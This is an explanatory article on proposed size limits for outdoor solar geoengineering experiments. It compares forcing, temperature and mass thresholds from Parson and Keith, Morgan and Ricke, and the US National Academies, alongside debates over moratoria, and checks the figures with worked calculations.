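# Size limits for outdoor solar geoengineering experiments

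## What outdoor experiments release and how their size is measured

Solar radiation modification (SRM), or solar geoengineering, covers proposed methods for cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight or letting more heat escape to space. Most research on it uses computer models. Volcanic eruptions and ship exhaust provide some real-world evidence, but nobody controls what a volcano emits, so some scientists want to release small, known amounts of material outdoors and measure the effects. Opponents fear that such tests will weaken efforts to cut emissions or gradually lead to full-scale use. Several proposals try to settle the dispute by allowing outdoor tests below some size limit and forbidding larger ones. Judging these proposals requires knowing what an experiment puts into the air and how to compare the size of a balloon flight with that of a decade of spraying.

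### The three methods

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) means adding small reflective particles, or gases that form them, to the stratosphere, the stable layer of air that begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and about 20 km up in the tropics. The most studied material is sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into droplets of sulphuric acid over about a month. Large volcanic eruptions also add sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review for policymakers, reports that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines added 10 to 15 million tonnes and caused a peak global cooling of 0.3 to 0.5°C. The particles stay up for a year or so, long enough for winds to spread them widely. Large particles have less surface for their mass and fall out sooner, so a tonne of them cools less. The US National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight*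 (2021) explains that researchers have looked at alternatives such as calcite because sulphate warms the stratosphere and may deplete ozone.

Marine cloud brightening (MCB) takes place much lower in the atmosphere. A sprayer on a ship or a coast releases a fine mist of seawater. The water evaporates, and the remaining salt grains rise into low ocean clouds, where each can seed a droplet. The same amount of cloud water divided among more, smaller droplets has more surface area and reflects more light. Ship exhaust already has this effect by accident, leaving bright streaks in the clouds above. The salt lasts only days or less, so the brightening stays close to the sprayer. Whether a cloud brightens depends on the weather and on how many particles it already holds, and some clouds may darken. When the Royal Society reviewed the evidence in October 2025, one field trial had shown that sprayed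 salt changes particle concentrations at the base of the clouds, but none had shown that it makes the clouds brighter.

Cirrus clouds, the thin ice clouds of the upper troposphere, trap more energy as heat than they reflect as sunlight. Cirrus cloud thinning (CCT) would seed them with particles on which ice forms easily, so that they form fewer, larger crystals that fall out sooner. This can only work where such particles are naturally scarce. The National Academies warn that seeding elsewhere could produce more numerous, smaller crystals, which would make the clouds last longer and cause warming. CCT is the least understood of the three methods. It does not reflect sunlight, but most writers group it with SRM because it raises the same issues.

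The quantities released so far are small. SRM360's 2025 overview, *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, includes a balloon that released about 400 g of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere.

### Process experiments and climate-response experiments

Process experiments test how particles or clouds behave, while climate-response experiments test how the climate reacts. *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (Keith, Duren and MacMartin, 2014) reports on a Harvard workshop where atmospheric scientists proposed experiments of both kinds, which differed enormously in size.

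SCoPEx, a Harvard plan that has since been cancelled, was at the small end of the range. A balloon with propellers would have released less than 1 kg of sulphur at an altitude of about 20 km, then flown back through the plume to measure how the particles clumped together and affected ozone chemistry. A kilogram is enough because the chemistry happens within small parcels of air. Global climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes tens of kilometres wide and can only approximate what happens inside each one. Much of the uncertainty about ozone concerns processes smaller than a box, and measuring a small plume can help reduce it.

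An experiment that tests the climate's response must have an effect large enough to detect above natural variation. Global reflected sunlight varies naturally by about 0.2 watts per square metre (W/m²) from year to year. Keith and colleagues described a climate-response experiment of 0.5 W/m² over the whole planet for ten years, using a million tonnes of sulphur a year. They conceded that such a test "may not be meaningfully distinct from a gradual deployment".

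Distinguishing plume chemistry from climate response resolves part of the dispute over field research. Small experiments can test plume chemistry, but some critics have held that no meaningful test is possible short of deployment, and they are nearly right about climate response. A rule can therefore allow plume studies without coming close to allowing a climate trial. Small tests of marine cloud brightening (MCB) are less useful for predicting the effects of large ones, because a brightened patch can alter the clouds around it. Researchers have proposed tests of intermediate size to bridge the gap.

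### From local forcing to a global average

Radiative forcing is the imbalance, measured in W/m², that a change creates between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. The Royal Society puts the forcing from carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times at about 2.3 W/m². A cooling influence has a negative forcing, but the proposed size limits are based only on magnitude.

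An experiment acts on a patch of sky for a while. To compare one with another, Parson and Keith (2013), in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, suggested multiplying forcing, area and duration, and expressing the product as an annual global average. Parson explained in Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013), a blog post on the paper, that "average" here means over the whole Earth and over a year. As a formula:

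annual global average forcing = local forcing × (area affected ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m²) × (duration ÷ 1 year)

where 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² is the surface area of the Earth.

A cloud-brightening test that changes the energy balance by 10 W/m² over 100 km² for one day affects about 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ of the Earth's surface for about 2.7 × 10⁻³ of a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives an average forcing of roughly 5 × 10⁻⁹ W/m² over the whole Earth and a full year. The forcing from carbon dioxide is more than 400 million times larger.

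Keith and colleagues used the same product but expressed it as energy, in joules. One W/m² over the whole Earth for a year is 1.6 × 10²² J. They put SCoPEx at 2.4 × 10¹² J, equivalent to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ W/m² over the whole Earth for a year, and the ten-year climate test at 8 × 10²² J, about 30 billion times more than SCoPEx.

For sulphur, a rough check from the mass gives a similar answer. Five climate models compared by the Royal Society turned 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, half of it sulphur by weight, into a forcing of between 0.8 and 2 W/m². Scaled down in proportion, a kilogram of sulphur yields 0.8 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ W/m². (Strict proportion probably understates it a little, because small injections make smaller and more effective particles.)

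However, this averaging hides local differences. The example above scores the same as a test of 100 W/m² over the same 100 km² lasting 2.4 hours, or one of 0.1 W/m² over 10,000 km² lasting a day. These tests are equivalent for the planet but not for someone underneath them. Keith and colleagues suggested local forcing multiplied by duration as a plausible measure of local impact, and by that measure the cloud-brightening tests are far larger than the stratospheric and cirrus ones. They concluded that no single metric captures an experiment's effect on the climate.

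Duration also needs a definition, because stratospheric particles can stay in the air for a year after the release ends. A sponsor who counts only the hours of spraying will understate the experiment's size unless they choose a value for local forcing that compensates.

*Defining Scales of Field Studies and Experiments to Assess Marine Cloud Brightening* (Doherty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) still builds its scale from the basic measures of spatial extent, duration and energy perturbation.

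### From forcing to temperature

The usual way to convert forcing to temperature is to use climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The best estimate is 3°C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. A doubling exerts a forcing of roughly 3.7 W/m², so each W/m², held until the climate settles, changes the global temperature by about 0.8°C, with a range of about 0.5 to 1.4°C.

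The climate takes a long time to settle under a sustained forcing because the oceans warm and cool slowly, and the air above them can't reach its new temperature until they have. In the model results that the Royal Society cites, about half of the full response occurs within ten years and only about two-thirds within a hundred.

A rough calculation shows that a brief forcing cools the surface much less than a sustained one. A forcing of −1 W/m² over the whole Earth for one year removes about 32 million joules per square metre. If all that heat comes out of the top 70 m of the ocean, that layer cools by about 0.15°C, then recovers once the forcing stops. The same forcing held for centuries would cool the surface by 0.8°C, about five times as much. By the same calculation, the cloud-brightening test in the worked example would lower the global temperature by less than a billionth of a degree.

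The Pinatubo eruption released 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide once and cooled the surface by 0.3 to 0.5°C at its peak. The Royal Society reports that injecting 8 to 16 million tonnes every year would cool the surface by about 1°C. Because the particles last around a year, annual injections would keep roughly one Pinatubo's worth of material in the air continuously, which gives the ocean time to respond.

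A limit in degrees and a limit in W/m² are therefore not interchangeable. Anyone who converts between them has to say how long the forcing lasts, and whether the temperature is the one reached during the test or the one the climate would eventually reach if the test never stopped.

### What a limit can restrict, and what happens at the limit

Rule-makers can attach a number to any of several quantities.

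| Quantity | In its favour | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of material | The operator can weigh it in advance | Particle size, altitude and chemistry, which decide what a gram does |
| Radiative forcing | Allows comparison across all three methods | Chemical effects; local effects, if averaged globally |
| Temperature effect | Closest to what SRM is for | Chemical effects; needs an assumed climate sensitivity |
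| Area | Easy to map and to relate to borders | The strength of the effect |
| Duration | Easy to state; short tests allow quick correction | The strength of the effect |
| Ozone loss | Covers a harm that forcing misses | Nearly everything about clouds |

Mass is the only one of these measures that an official could check by weighing the material. Forcing and temperature have to be calculated, and for small tests nobody can confirm the results afterwards. The Royal Society cites an estimate that a three-month stratospheric experiment in the tropics would need three times the effect of the Pinatubo eruption for satellites to confidently detect the change in the Earth's energy balance. In practice, compliance with a forcing limit a million times lower than that would have to be judged from a model's predictions.

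The reliability of the prediction depends on the method. Results from the sulphur models above differed by a factor of two and a half. For sea salt, three models running nominally identical spraying strategies produced between 0.04 and 0.7 W/m² for each million tonnes sprayed per year, a spread of more than seventeenfold. A cap on tonnes released therefore determines the forcing fairly well for sulphur but hardly at all for salt.

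The number also needs a legal consequence. The proposals all use the word "threshold", which makes it easy to miss that they attach different consequences to it. An exemption limit is a value below which an experiment may proceed with only light duties. A ceiling is a value above which no experiment may proceed. A trigger is a value above which some duty applies, such as reporting or an environmental review, but nothing is forbidden. One millionth of a W/m² could serve as any of the three. A test just above that value would require more paperwork if it were a trigger, but would be prohibited if it were a ceiling.

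Parson and Keith proposed combining two of these devices, an exemption limit for small tests and a ceiling ten thousand times higher, above which a moratorium would apply. They deliberately left the range between without a rule. Below the exemption limit, a project would still have to announce its plans in a public registry, publish its results and obey environmental, health and safety law. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds outdoor tests, applies a ceiling based on duration. SRM360 reports that the effects of any experiment must dissipate within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Triggers are more often found in general environmental law. In *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026) identify a class of tests that are technically feasible now but would probably cross existing regulatory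 thresholds. They argue that a simple division into "small" and "large" fails to describe this class.

Any of these values can apply to each experiment separately or to all experiments together. The cloud-brightening test worked out above falls far below the exemption limit of one millionth of a W/m² that Parson and Keith suggested, but about 190 tests of that size in the same year would reach it. Only an aggregate limit, which caps the summed effect of all experiments in a year, would restrict the total.

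## The allowed zone and the two-threshold proposal

In *Cooling the Earth Through Solar Radiation Management* (2010), Granger Morgan and Katharine Ricke argued that scientists should be free to run "modest low-level field studies" without formal international approval. Morgan headed the department of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, where Ricke was a doctoral student. They wrote the paper for the International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss-based organisation that studies emerging global risks. They admitted that "modest low-level" still needed a precise definition and suggested how researchers might develop one.

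### A zone without numbers

They suggested an allowed zone, a region bounded on several variables. Their illustration has three axes: the change in average global forcing, how long that change lasts, and the change in how fast ozone breaks down. An experiment qualifies only if it stays within the limits on all three. Ozone needs its own axis because a particle that reflects hardly any sunlight can still provide a surface for the reactions that destroy ozone.

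The axes have no numbers. Morgan and Ricke wanted research to determine which variables to include, where to put the limits and what shape the zone should have. An international scientific body, such as the council of the world's science academies, would then vet the result informally. Scientists working inside the zone would still be subject to national law, and they would have to announce their studies publicly, release all their results and accept informal assessment by their colleagues.

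A box-shaped zone would exclude some harmless tests. David Keith, the physicist who later wrote the two-threshold proposal with Parson, had suggested engineered particles that would levitate themselves, perhaps above the ozone layer, and could stay up far longer than droplets of sulphuric acid. A very small quantity would exert almost no forcing, but it might remain in the air long after any time limit designed for sulphur had passed. Morgan and Ricke therefore drew a second version of the zone, extended along the duration axis to allow tiny amounts of long-lived particles. Nobody could retrieve these particles if they caused problems, so safety would depend entirely on keeping the quantity small.

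For experiments outside the zone, Morgan and Ricke proposed a norm rather than a fixed barrier. The further an experiment went beyond the boundary, the more extensive its international vetting should be. This avoids treating a test just above the limit very differently from one just below it. But it requires a way to measure distance from the boundary, and the three axes have different units. Someone would have to decide whether doubling the permitted ozone loss takes an experiment as far outside the zone as doubling the permitted duration.

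Three years later, Morgan, Robert Nordhaus and Paul Gottlieb proposed a much stricter boundary in *Needed* (2013), published in Issues in Science and Technology. They wanted a voluntary code of practice, which the United States would develop first and then urge on other countries. The code would provide for open access to results and define an allowed zone of experiments unlikely to harm health, safety or the environment. Researchers would also agree not to run any field test outside the zone until a clear national and international governance framework existed. The edge of the zone was therefore both an exemption limit and a ceiling, whereas the 2010 version had only an exemption limit, with gradually stricter vetting above it. They preferred a voluntary code to a law partly because they feared clumsy reporting rules would drive research abroad. Federal agencies could later write the code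 into their grants and contracts.

Morgan, Nordhaus and Gottlieb also wanted objective criteria for which experiments the code covered. They called it "deeply problematic" to separate SRM research from ordinary atmospheric science by the experimenters' intent. A limit on forcing or ozone loss would apply equally to two teams that each released a kilogram of sulphur at the same altitude, even if one was studying ozone chemistry and the other was preparing for SRM. A rule based on intent would restrict only the second team, and only if it admitted its purpose.

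Objective limits don't entirely remove the question of purpose, though. Ship exhaust brightens clouds, so a forcing limit that ignored purpose would apply to shipping companies as well as scientists. To exempt shipping, a rule-maker has to define SRM research first and apply the limit only to that. The Issues in Science and Technology article acknowledges this and puts the definition of SRM at the top of its list of unsettled issues. It also gives no figures for the allowed zone.

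### Two limits with a gap between them

Parson and Keith did give figures, also in spring 2013. Several expert groups had by then agreed that large interventions need more control than small ones, but none had said where "small" ends. Parson and Keith thought the debate was stuck between people who wanted strict control of all field research, however tiny, and scientists who rejected any new control. Like Morgan's group, they argued that rules based on purpose would encourage researchers to hide their purpose.

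The proposal sets a ceiling for SRM at an annual global average forcing of about 10⁻² W/m². Above it, the proposal calls for a moratorium in which scientists would declare that such large interventions serve no present scientific purpose and pledge not to carry them out. Governments would pledge not to conduct, fund or allow them.

Participating governments would agree to allow scientifically valuable research below the exemption limit of about 10⁻⁶ W/m². Researchers would have to register their projects, publish the results and comply with safety law, as described earlier, and Parson's post on Legal Planet adds the normal review of scientific merit. Parson and Keith also wanted the same best-practice environmental and safety rules, perhaps borrowed from a leading jurisdiction, to apply to every project wherever it took place, so that a sponsor would gain nothing by moving a balloon launch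 to the country with the weakest law.

Parson and Keith did not trust scientists to enforce the scheme on themselves. A project that raises money outside science escapes peer review and the conditions research funders impose, as a village-funded ocean fertilisation project off Canada did in 2012. They therefore wanted government authority behind both limits, although they thought funding agencies and regulators could begin by coordinating their decisions informally, without new laws or treaties. Parson conceded that the scheme would not compel any government to take part.

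Both numbers are illustrative, and Parson and Keith accepted that the ceiling might differ between types of project. They expected few proposals between the two limits because they saw little scientific value in tests of that size. Later work on mid-sized experiments has put that judgement in doubt.

Because the proposal sets no rule for that range, a test at 10⁻³ W/m² would face neither the moratorium nor any duty that the proposal names. Yet a test ten thousand times smaller, at 10⁻⁷ W/m², would have to be listed in the registry and have its data published. Morgan and Ricke's norm would suit this range well, since under it scrutiny increases with the size of the test.

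The proposals also treat long experiments differently. Because Parson and Keith's measure multiplies forcing by duration, it allows weak effects that last for months, which is part of what Morgan and Ricke wanted from their extension along the duration axis. But an annual average barely reflects persistence beyond a year. Particles that exert 10⁻⁶ W/m² for ten years score 10⁻⁶ in each of those years, the same as particles that fall out after one. To account for the difference, a regulator would have to add up the annual scores or, like Morgan and Ricke, set a separate limit on duration.

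### How large the two numbers are

A global annual average of 10⁻⁶ W/m² amounts to about 510 megawatts over the Earth's whole surface, roughly the output of one medium-sized power station. An average of 10⁻² W/m² amounts to 5.1 million megawatts, around a quarter of the rate at which humanity uses energy.

| | Exemption limit (10⁻⁶ W/m²) | Ceiling (10⁻² W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, averaged over the Earth and a year | 510 megawatts | 5.1 million megawatts |
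| Share of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide | 1 part in 3.7 million | 1 part in 370 |
| Time in which rising carbon dioxide adds as much forcing | 17 minutes | 4 months |
| Sulphur dioxide released into the stratosphere in a year | 10 to 25 tonnes | 100,000 to 250,000 tonnes |
| Area of cloud brightened by 10 W/m² for a whole year | 51 km² | 510,000 km², about the size of Spain |

The second row uses 3.7 W/m² for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The third assumes a concentration of about 425 parts per million, rising by 2.5 a year, which adds roughly 0.03 W/m² annually. This comparison slightly understates carbon dioxide's effect, because its forcing will last for centuries, while most of the forcing from a sulphur test would disappear within a year or two. The sulphur dioxide row scales down the Royal Society's model results in proportion.

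By these measures the exemption limit is generous to stratospheric research. The balloon that released 400 g of sulphur dioxide carried less than a twenty-thousandth of what the limit allows, and SCoPEx would have been nearly 7,000 times below it. Keith was developing a stratospheric ozone experiment when he and Parson wrote the proposal, and they disclosed this in the paper. By contrast, a sulphur test at the proposal's upper threshold would need 1 or 2 per cent of the sulphur Mount Pinatubo put into the stratosphere, every year it ran.

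The tonnages are much less certain than the table suggests. Morgan and Ricke quoted an older estimate that 13,000 tons of sulphate a day in the stratosphere would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scaling that down in proportion gives an exemption limit of about 1.3 tons of sulphate a year. The newer models give at least 15 tonnes once the sulphur dioxide has turned into acid. A regulator who had converted the limit into a weight in 2010 would have set it more than ten times too low by the newer estimates. Keeping the limit in W/m² lets the permitted weight change as the science does, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever chooses the model.

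Parson and Keith chose the ceiling as a level at which the global climate response would be barely detectable. Parson explained on Legal Planet that it was about a hundredth of the total human forcing at the time, and about the smallest disturbance that a decade or so of climate monitoring could detect. That detection limit looks optimistic, because if the natural variation of about 0.2 W/m² in reflected sunlight is independent from year to year, averaging ten years still leaves about 0.06 W/m² of noise, six times the ceiling. Holding the forcing at the ceiling until the climate settled would lower the global temperature by only about 0.008°C.

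The ceiling is therefore stricter than the reason for it requires, and it rules out every climate-response experiment. Keith and his colleagues described a ten-year test at 0.5 W/m², which is fifty times the ceiling. Opponents of SRM may welcome that margin, but a future government could raise the ceiling tenfold and correctly say that it was still applying Parson and Keith's principle.

### A ceiling in exchange for small tests

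Parson described the two limits as a potential bargain. Supporters of research would get small tests, with modest extra duties, and opponents would get a moratorium on large ones. Many opponents fear that a series of steps, each slightly larger than the last, will end in deployment without anyone having openly decided on it, though few think that a kilogram of sulphur will damage the climate. A ceiling addresses the fear of gradual escalation, which a safety assessment of the first balloon cannot do.

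Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, asked why anyone should suspend large interventions that nobody was proposing. Their main answer was that a moratorium might calm public concern and so win consent for small-scale research. They also considered the worry that research creates careers, routines and commercial interests which later push governments towards deployment. They found the strongest versions of this argument vague and unpersuasive but still thought the risk worth reducing. All of these pressures could develop even if experiments stayed below a ceiling of 10⁻² W/m². Herzog and Parson suggested lowering the ceiling while leaving the exemption limit unchanged, limiting private funding, and setting breakpoints at which a research programme would stop unless someone explicitly decided to continue it.

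The two sides make their concessions at different times. Researchers give up experiments they have no plans to run, so they lose almost nothing today. Opponents stop resisting tests that could happen next year in return for a promise about the distant future. The bargain is worth accepting for opponents only if they believe the upper limit will still be in force when someone wants to exceed it.

McLaren and Corry still think a deal of this kind is possible. In *Solar geoengineering research faces geopolitical deadlock* (2025), they draw on their observation of the United Nations Environment Assembly, where an attempt at international cooperation collapsed in February 2024. They argue that pursuing the science first and the politics later has failed, and that countries' apparent agreement on not deploying SRM could provide a basis for coordinated research. The restriction on deployment would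 then come before the permission for research, which is the reverse of the order most researchers would like.

Other opponents would reject an allowed zone however low its ceiling. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign wants an international agreement that rules out outdoor experiments and public research funding as well as deployment. Its *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026) puts the campaign's academic support at more than 600 people.

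Politicians have meanwhile moved towards moratoria that mention no size. In April 2026, the EU's foreign ministers called for a moratorium on "deployment of SRM technologies" in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026). The text sets no forcing limit or condition for ending the moratorium, though it commits the EU to further talks on governance, including governance of research. Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate*, a commentary from a European think tank, welcomed the call but warned that a moratorium on deployment must not become one on research.

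Research and deployment are harder to tell apart without a numerical size limit. The same commentary mentions Make Sunsets, an American company that sells "cooling credits" and sends up sulphur dioxide in weather balloons. Its releases are minute, but they are deployment in the sense that customers pay for the cooling. A government that put a million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere every year for a decade could call it an experiment. A moratorium on deployment might therefore stop the company but not the government. Parson and Keith's ceiling would rule out the government's project, and the company would have to persuade reviewers that its balloons had scientific value.

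### How a moratorium ends

Parson and Keith left the moratorium's duration and the conditions for ending it to "delicate negotiation". They said that it could not be a permanent, unconditional ban, because the world might one day need SRM, but that it had to be long and firm enough to reassure people that small tests would not slide into deployment. These aims conflict because a moratorium that is harder to end reassures opponents more, but may also become the permanent ban that Parson and Keith wanted to avoid.

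Herzog and Parson looked for guidance in twelve earlier moratoria, on subjects from whaling to nuclear tests. They sorted them by purpose:

- A *risk-management moratorium* suspends a poorly understood activity while people study its dangers and develop controls.
- A *bargaining moratorium* stops states from doing something tempting and provocative while they negotiate.
- A *principled-conflict moratorium* marks a partial victory for people who think the activity is wrong in itself.

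The purpose of a moratorium affects what counts as a reason to end it. Better knowledge can justify ending one meant to manage risk, and a treaty can justify ending one meant as a bargaining tool. Neither will satisfy people who are opposed on principle, and they will try to keep the moratorium in place or turn it into a ban.

Parson and Keith's ceiling is mainly a way to manage risk, and the model for this kind of limit is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. Scientists suspended certain experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and agreed to resume under strict guidelines. They could resume because the danger was that organisms would escape from a laboratory, and they could improve containment without running the suspended experiments.

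SRM offers no such separation. Herzog and Parson point out that small experiments will only partly reveal the risks of larger ones, so further progress requires larger experiments, each with new uncertainties. If the moratorium is to last until the risks of large tests are well understood, the tests it allows can't provide that understanding. The way out, which Herzog and Parson accept, is to raise the limit in stages. They recommend an initial term of perhaps ten years, then periodic review of what the moratorium covers, with political decisions playing a larger part as the tests grow. Opponents may think this looks very much like the slide towards deployment that the limit was supposed to prevent.

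A bargaining moratorium would avoid this circle, since it could end when states agreed at least provisionally on how to govern SRM. Herzog and Parson suggest ten-year terms for this type too, renewable for ten years at a time, with participation by the dozen or so powers that could act alone. But a forcing limit is a poor way to define what such a moratorium forbids. States might find a secret research programme or a declared right to cool the planet unilaterally, neither of which can be measured in W/m², more provocative than a large, open experiment.

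Herzog and Parson expected principled opposition to matter less as climate change grew worse and people weighed the risks of SRM against the risks of going without it. So far there is little sign of that. The Centre for Future Generations counts three calls for non-use from African states since 2023. According to SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, lawmakers in 37 US states and in Congress proposed bans between 2023 and July 2026, influenced partly by the conspiracy theory that aircraft are already spraying the population.

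The international lawyers Biniaz and Bodansky (2025) make the fullest recent case against a negotiated moratorium in *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment Should Get a Chilly Reception*, an article for Just Security. They consider deployment premature but expect a moratorium would be very hard to undo. They note that governments adopted a pause in commercial whaling in 1982, pending a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks, and that it has since become a ban in practice. They also cite a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which people often describe as a general moratorium even though it only invited governments to consider guidance against geoengineering, with an exception for small-scale research.

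The whaling case is particularly discouraging for anyone who hopes research will end a moratorium. Herzog and Parson recount that the whaling commission's own scientists repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without risk of extinction. Opponents of whaling responded by criticising the scientists' methods or the enforcement of catch limits, and the moratorium stayed in place. Lifting it takes a three-quarters majority, so a large minority can keep it in force whatever the scientists find.

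Vague conditions can have the same effect. The 2010 biodiversity decision asks governments to hold back until "effective" control mechanisms exist, and Biniaz and Bodansky doubt that countries would ever agree on what that means. In the SRM360 article, Josh Horton gives the example of changes to inheritable human genes, where the conditions for lifting a moratorium were so demanding or ill-defined that the moratorium amounted to a ban. Recent SRM proposals have similar wording. In 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended that an EU-wide moratorium end only with a scientific and political consensus. They named no condition for ending the global agreement they wanted to follow it.

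These precedents suggest that a moratorium's default matters more than its stated goal. A deadlock ends a moratorium that has an expiry date, because supporters need a majority to renew it, but prolongs one that lasts until countries agree that some condition holds. Herzog and Parson's ten-year terms could work either way, depending on whether renewal is automatic. An expiry date reduces the danger of an accidental ban, but it also means that a failed vote in ten years could remove the protection opponents bargained for.

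To avoid the negotiation, Biniaz and Bodansky propose that individual governments and research funders declare deployment premature and announce limits on their own work. They could, for instance, rule out experiments that exceed a specified forcing, release more than a defined quantity of material or cannot be reversed. A funder could adopt such limits immediately and revise them as knowledge improved, but it could abandon them just as quickly. Self-imposed limits are therefore much less reassuring than negotiated ones to anyone who worries about what researchers will want to do next.

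## The National Academies' limits on temperature and mass

In March 2021, a committee of the US National Academies proposed numerical limits that a government or research funder could apply to its own work. Its 16 members included Katharine Ricke, who had helped devise the allowed zone, and Douglas MacMartin, a co-author of the Harvard workshop paper. An earlier committee's report, the National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015), opposed deployment "at scales sufficient to alter climate" and said any research on that scale should proceed from smaller, less risky projects to larger ones, but it gave no figure for where such scales begin.

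The 2021 committee thought a numerical limit would help identify releases "too large to qualify as research". It proposed separate limits for temperature and mass, and an experiment has to stay within both.

| | One experiment | All experiments worldwide in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Change in global mean temperature, averaged over 100 years | 100 nanokelvin | 1 microkelvin |
| The same effect, averaged over one year | 10 microkelvin | 100 microkelvin |
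| Material released | 1,000 kg | 10,000 kg |

A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, a microkelvin is a millionth of that and a nanokelvin is a billionth.

The committee was concerned about effects on the climate and, separately, about whether the released material might harm people or ecosystems. A few kilograms of poisonous powder would meet any temperature limit, and a mass limit could allow unusually efficient particles that cool the planet more than a much heavier load of sulphate.

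The committee also kept the limits low because it feared that moving too quickly towards outdoor tests would provoke public objections, and then delays or restrictions. It judged that tests within these limits could still resolve many uncertainties about how particles and clouds behave.

### How the committee reached its numbers

The committee based its temperature limits on the smallest change in global mean temperature that scientists can currently detect. It assumed that researchers worldwide were unlikely to run more than ten experiments a year, and it wanted the combined effect of ten experiments at the limit to stay at about a tenth of that change. Each experiment is therefore limited to a hundredth of it, or 100 nanokelvin. Ten such experiments add up to the aggregate limit of 1 microkelvin.

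Working backwards implies that the smallest detectable change is about 10 microkelvin averaged over a century, or a thousandth of a degree in a single year. This calculation does not show that anyone could detect so small a change.

The wide margin for individual experiments is useful even with an aggregate limit, because the committee doubted that anyone could enforce the aggregate. Teams in several countries could each obey the individual limit and together exceed the total, and some might not disclose their work. Even if the aggregate limit failed completely, it would take 100 experiments in one year, all at the individual limit, to produce a detectable change.

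There is also no rule for dividing up the total. The committee said only that each country's contribution, including the United States', should be well below it. Suppose 30 teams each plan to release 500 kg in the same year. Every team complies with the individual limit, but together they would release 15,000 kg, so ten would have to wait. The public registry the committee recommended would show the excess but not determine who goes first. The question isn't urgent yet. In May 2026, Redmond Roche and colleagues wrote of only "several localized experiments" that had taken place or were in development.

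The mass limits have a weaker basis. The committee's general rule is that a release should be at least 100 times smaller than the quantity that could cause either a detectable temperature change or adverse environmental effects. For a limit of 1,000 kg, this implies that these effects begin at 100,000 kg or more, but the committee offered no calculation to support that figure. It argued instead that firework displays and aircraft dumping fuel release far more. The same limit also applies to every material, although a tonne of sea salt over the ocean and a tonne of mineral dust in the stratosphere would have very different effects.

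### Averaging over a century

The committee specified a 100-year period for temperature so that one scale would cover both short-lived sea salt and longer-lived stratospheric particles. An experiment that cooled the planet by 10 microkelvin for one year and then had no further effect would count as 100 nanokelvin, because the regulator would average the cooling over 100 years.

Measuring the effect over a century corrects the weakness in Parson and Keith's annual average, which barely reflects how long particles stay up beyond a year. Particles that stay up for ten years then count ten times as much as particles that fall out after one.

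The committee also wanted a fair comparison with carbon dioxide, which warms the planet for far longer than a century. By the report's figures, letting warming reach 2°C instead of 1.5°C would allow an extra 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At that rate, roughly 160,000 tonnes would warm the planet by 100 nanokelvin. In 2019, the world emitted that much about every two minutes.

Like a limit based on the annual global average, the rule is lenient towards brief, intense, local tests. The committee accepted this, noting that the rule would allow detectable cooling over a small area, typically of ocean, as long as scientists could not detect it in the global average.

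### The ship-track example

The committee used a ship track, the bright streak that exhaust leaves in low cloud, as an example to show that useful experiments could fit under the temperature limit. It said an MCB experiment designed to comply with the limit would be equivalent to a typical track that changes albedo (the share of sunlight reflected) by more than 15 per cent over 2,500 km² for six hours.

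The calculation needs a figure for incoming sunlight. Haywood et al. (2025) use 1,365 W/m² for sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, which comes to 341 W/m² when averaged over day, night and all latitudes. If the cloud reflects an extra 15 per cent of that light:

local forcing = 0.15 × 341 ≈ 51 W/m²

annual global average forcing = 51 × (2,500 ÷ 510,000,000) × (6 ÷ 8,766) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ W/m²

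The second bracket is six hours divided by the number of hours in a year. Multiplying the result by 0.8°C per W/m² gives about 140 nanokelvin averaged over one year, or 1.4 nanokelvin averaged over 100 years.

The factor of 0.8 applies to a climate that has fully adjusted, so it overstates the cooling during the year of the test. It is more accurate for the century average, but only about two-thirds of the full effect arrives within 100 years. Accounting for this would reduce the century figure from 1.4 to about 0.9 nanokelvin.

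The example therefore matches the limit only if the averaging period is one year. Averaged over the 100 years that the committee specified, the ship track's effect is about one-seventieth of the 100-nanokelvin limit. The effect shrinks by more than two-thirds if "15 percent" means 15 per cent of the Earth's average albedo of 0.30, and roughly triples if the six hours fall around midday in the subtropics. Under these readings the century average ranges from about 0.4 to 4 nanokelvin, still far below the limit.

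The formal recommendation explicitly sets the individual limit at 100 nanokelvin over 100 years, equivalent to 10 microkelvin "normalized to a 1-yr time horizon". The ship track complies with that limit, but the limit allows much larger experiments. A single experiment could brighten clouds as strongly as the ship track over about 180,000 km², an area larger than England, for six hours and still comply.

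The period chosen also determines how the limit compares with Parson and Keith's proposed exemption limit of 10⁻⁶ W/m². The table converts temperature to forcing at 0.8°C per W/m².

| | Averaged over 100 years, as the committee recommended | Averaged over one year, as the example suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nanokelvin expressed as annual global average forcing | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ W/m² | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ W/m² |
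| Compared with 10⁻⁶ W/m² | About 12 times looser | 8 times stricter |
| Effect of the ship track | 1.4 nanokelvin | 140 nanokelvin |

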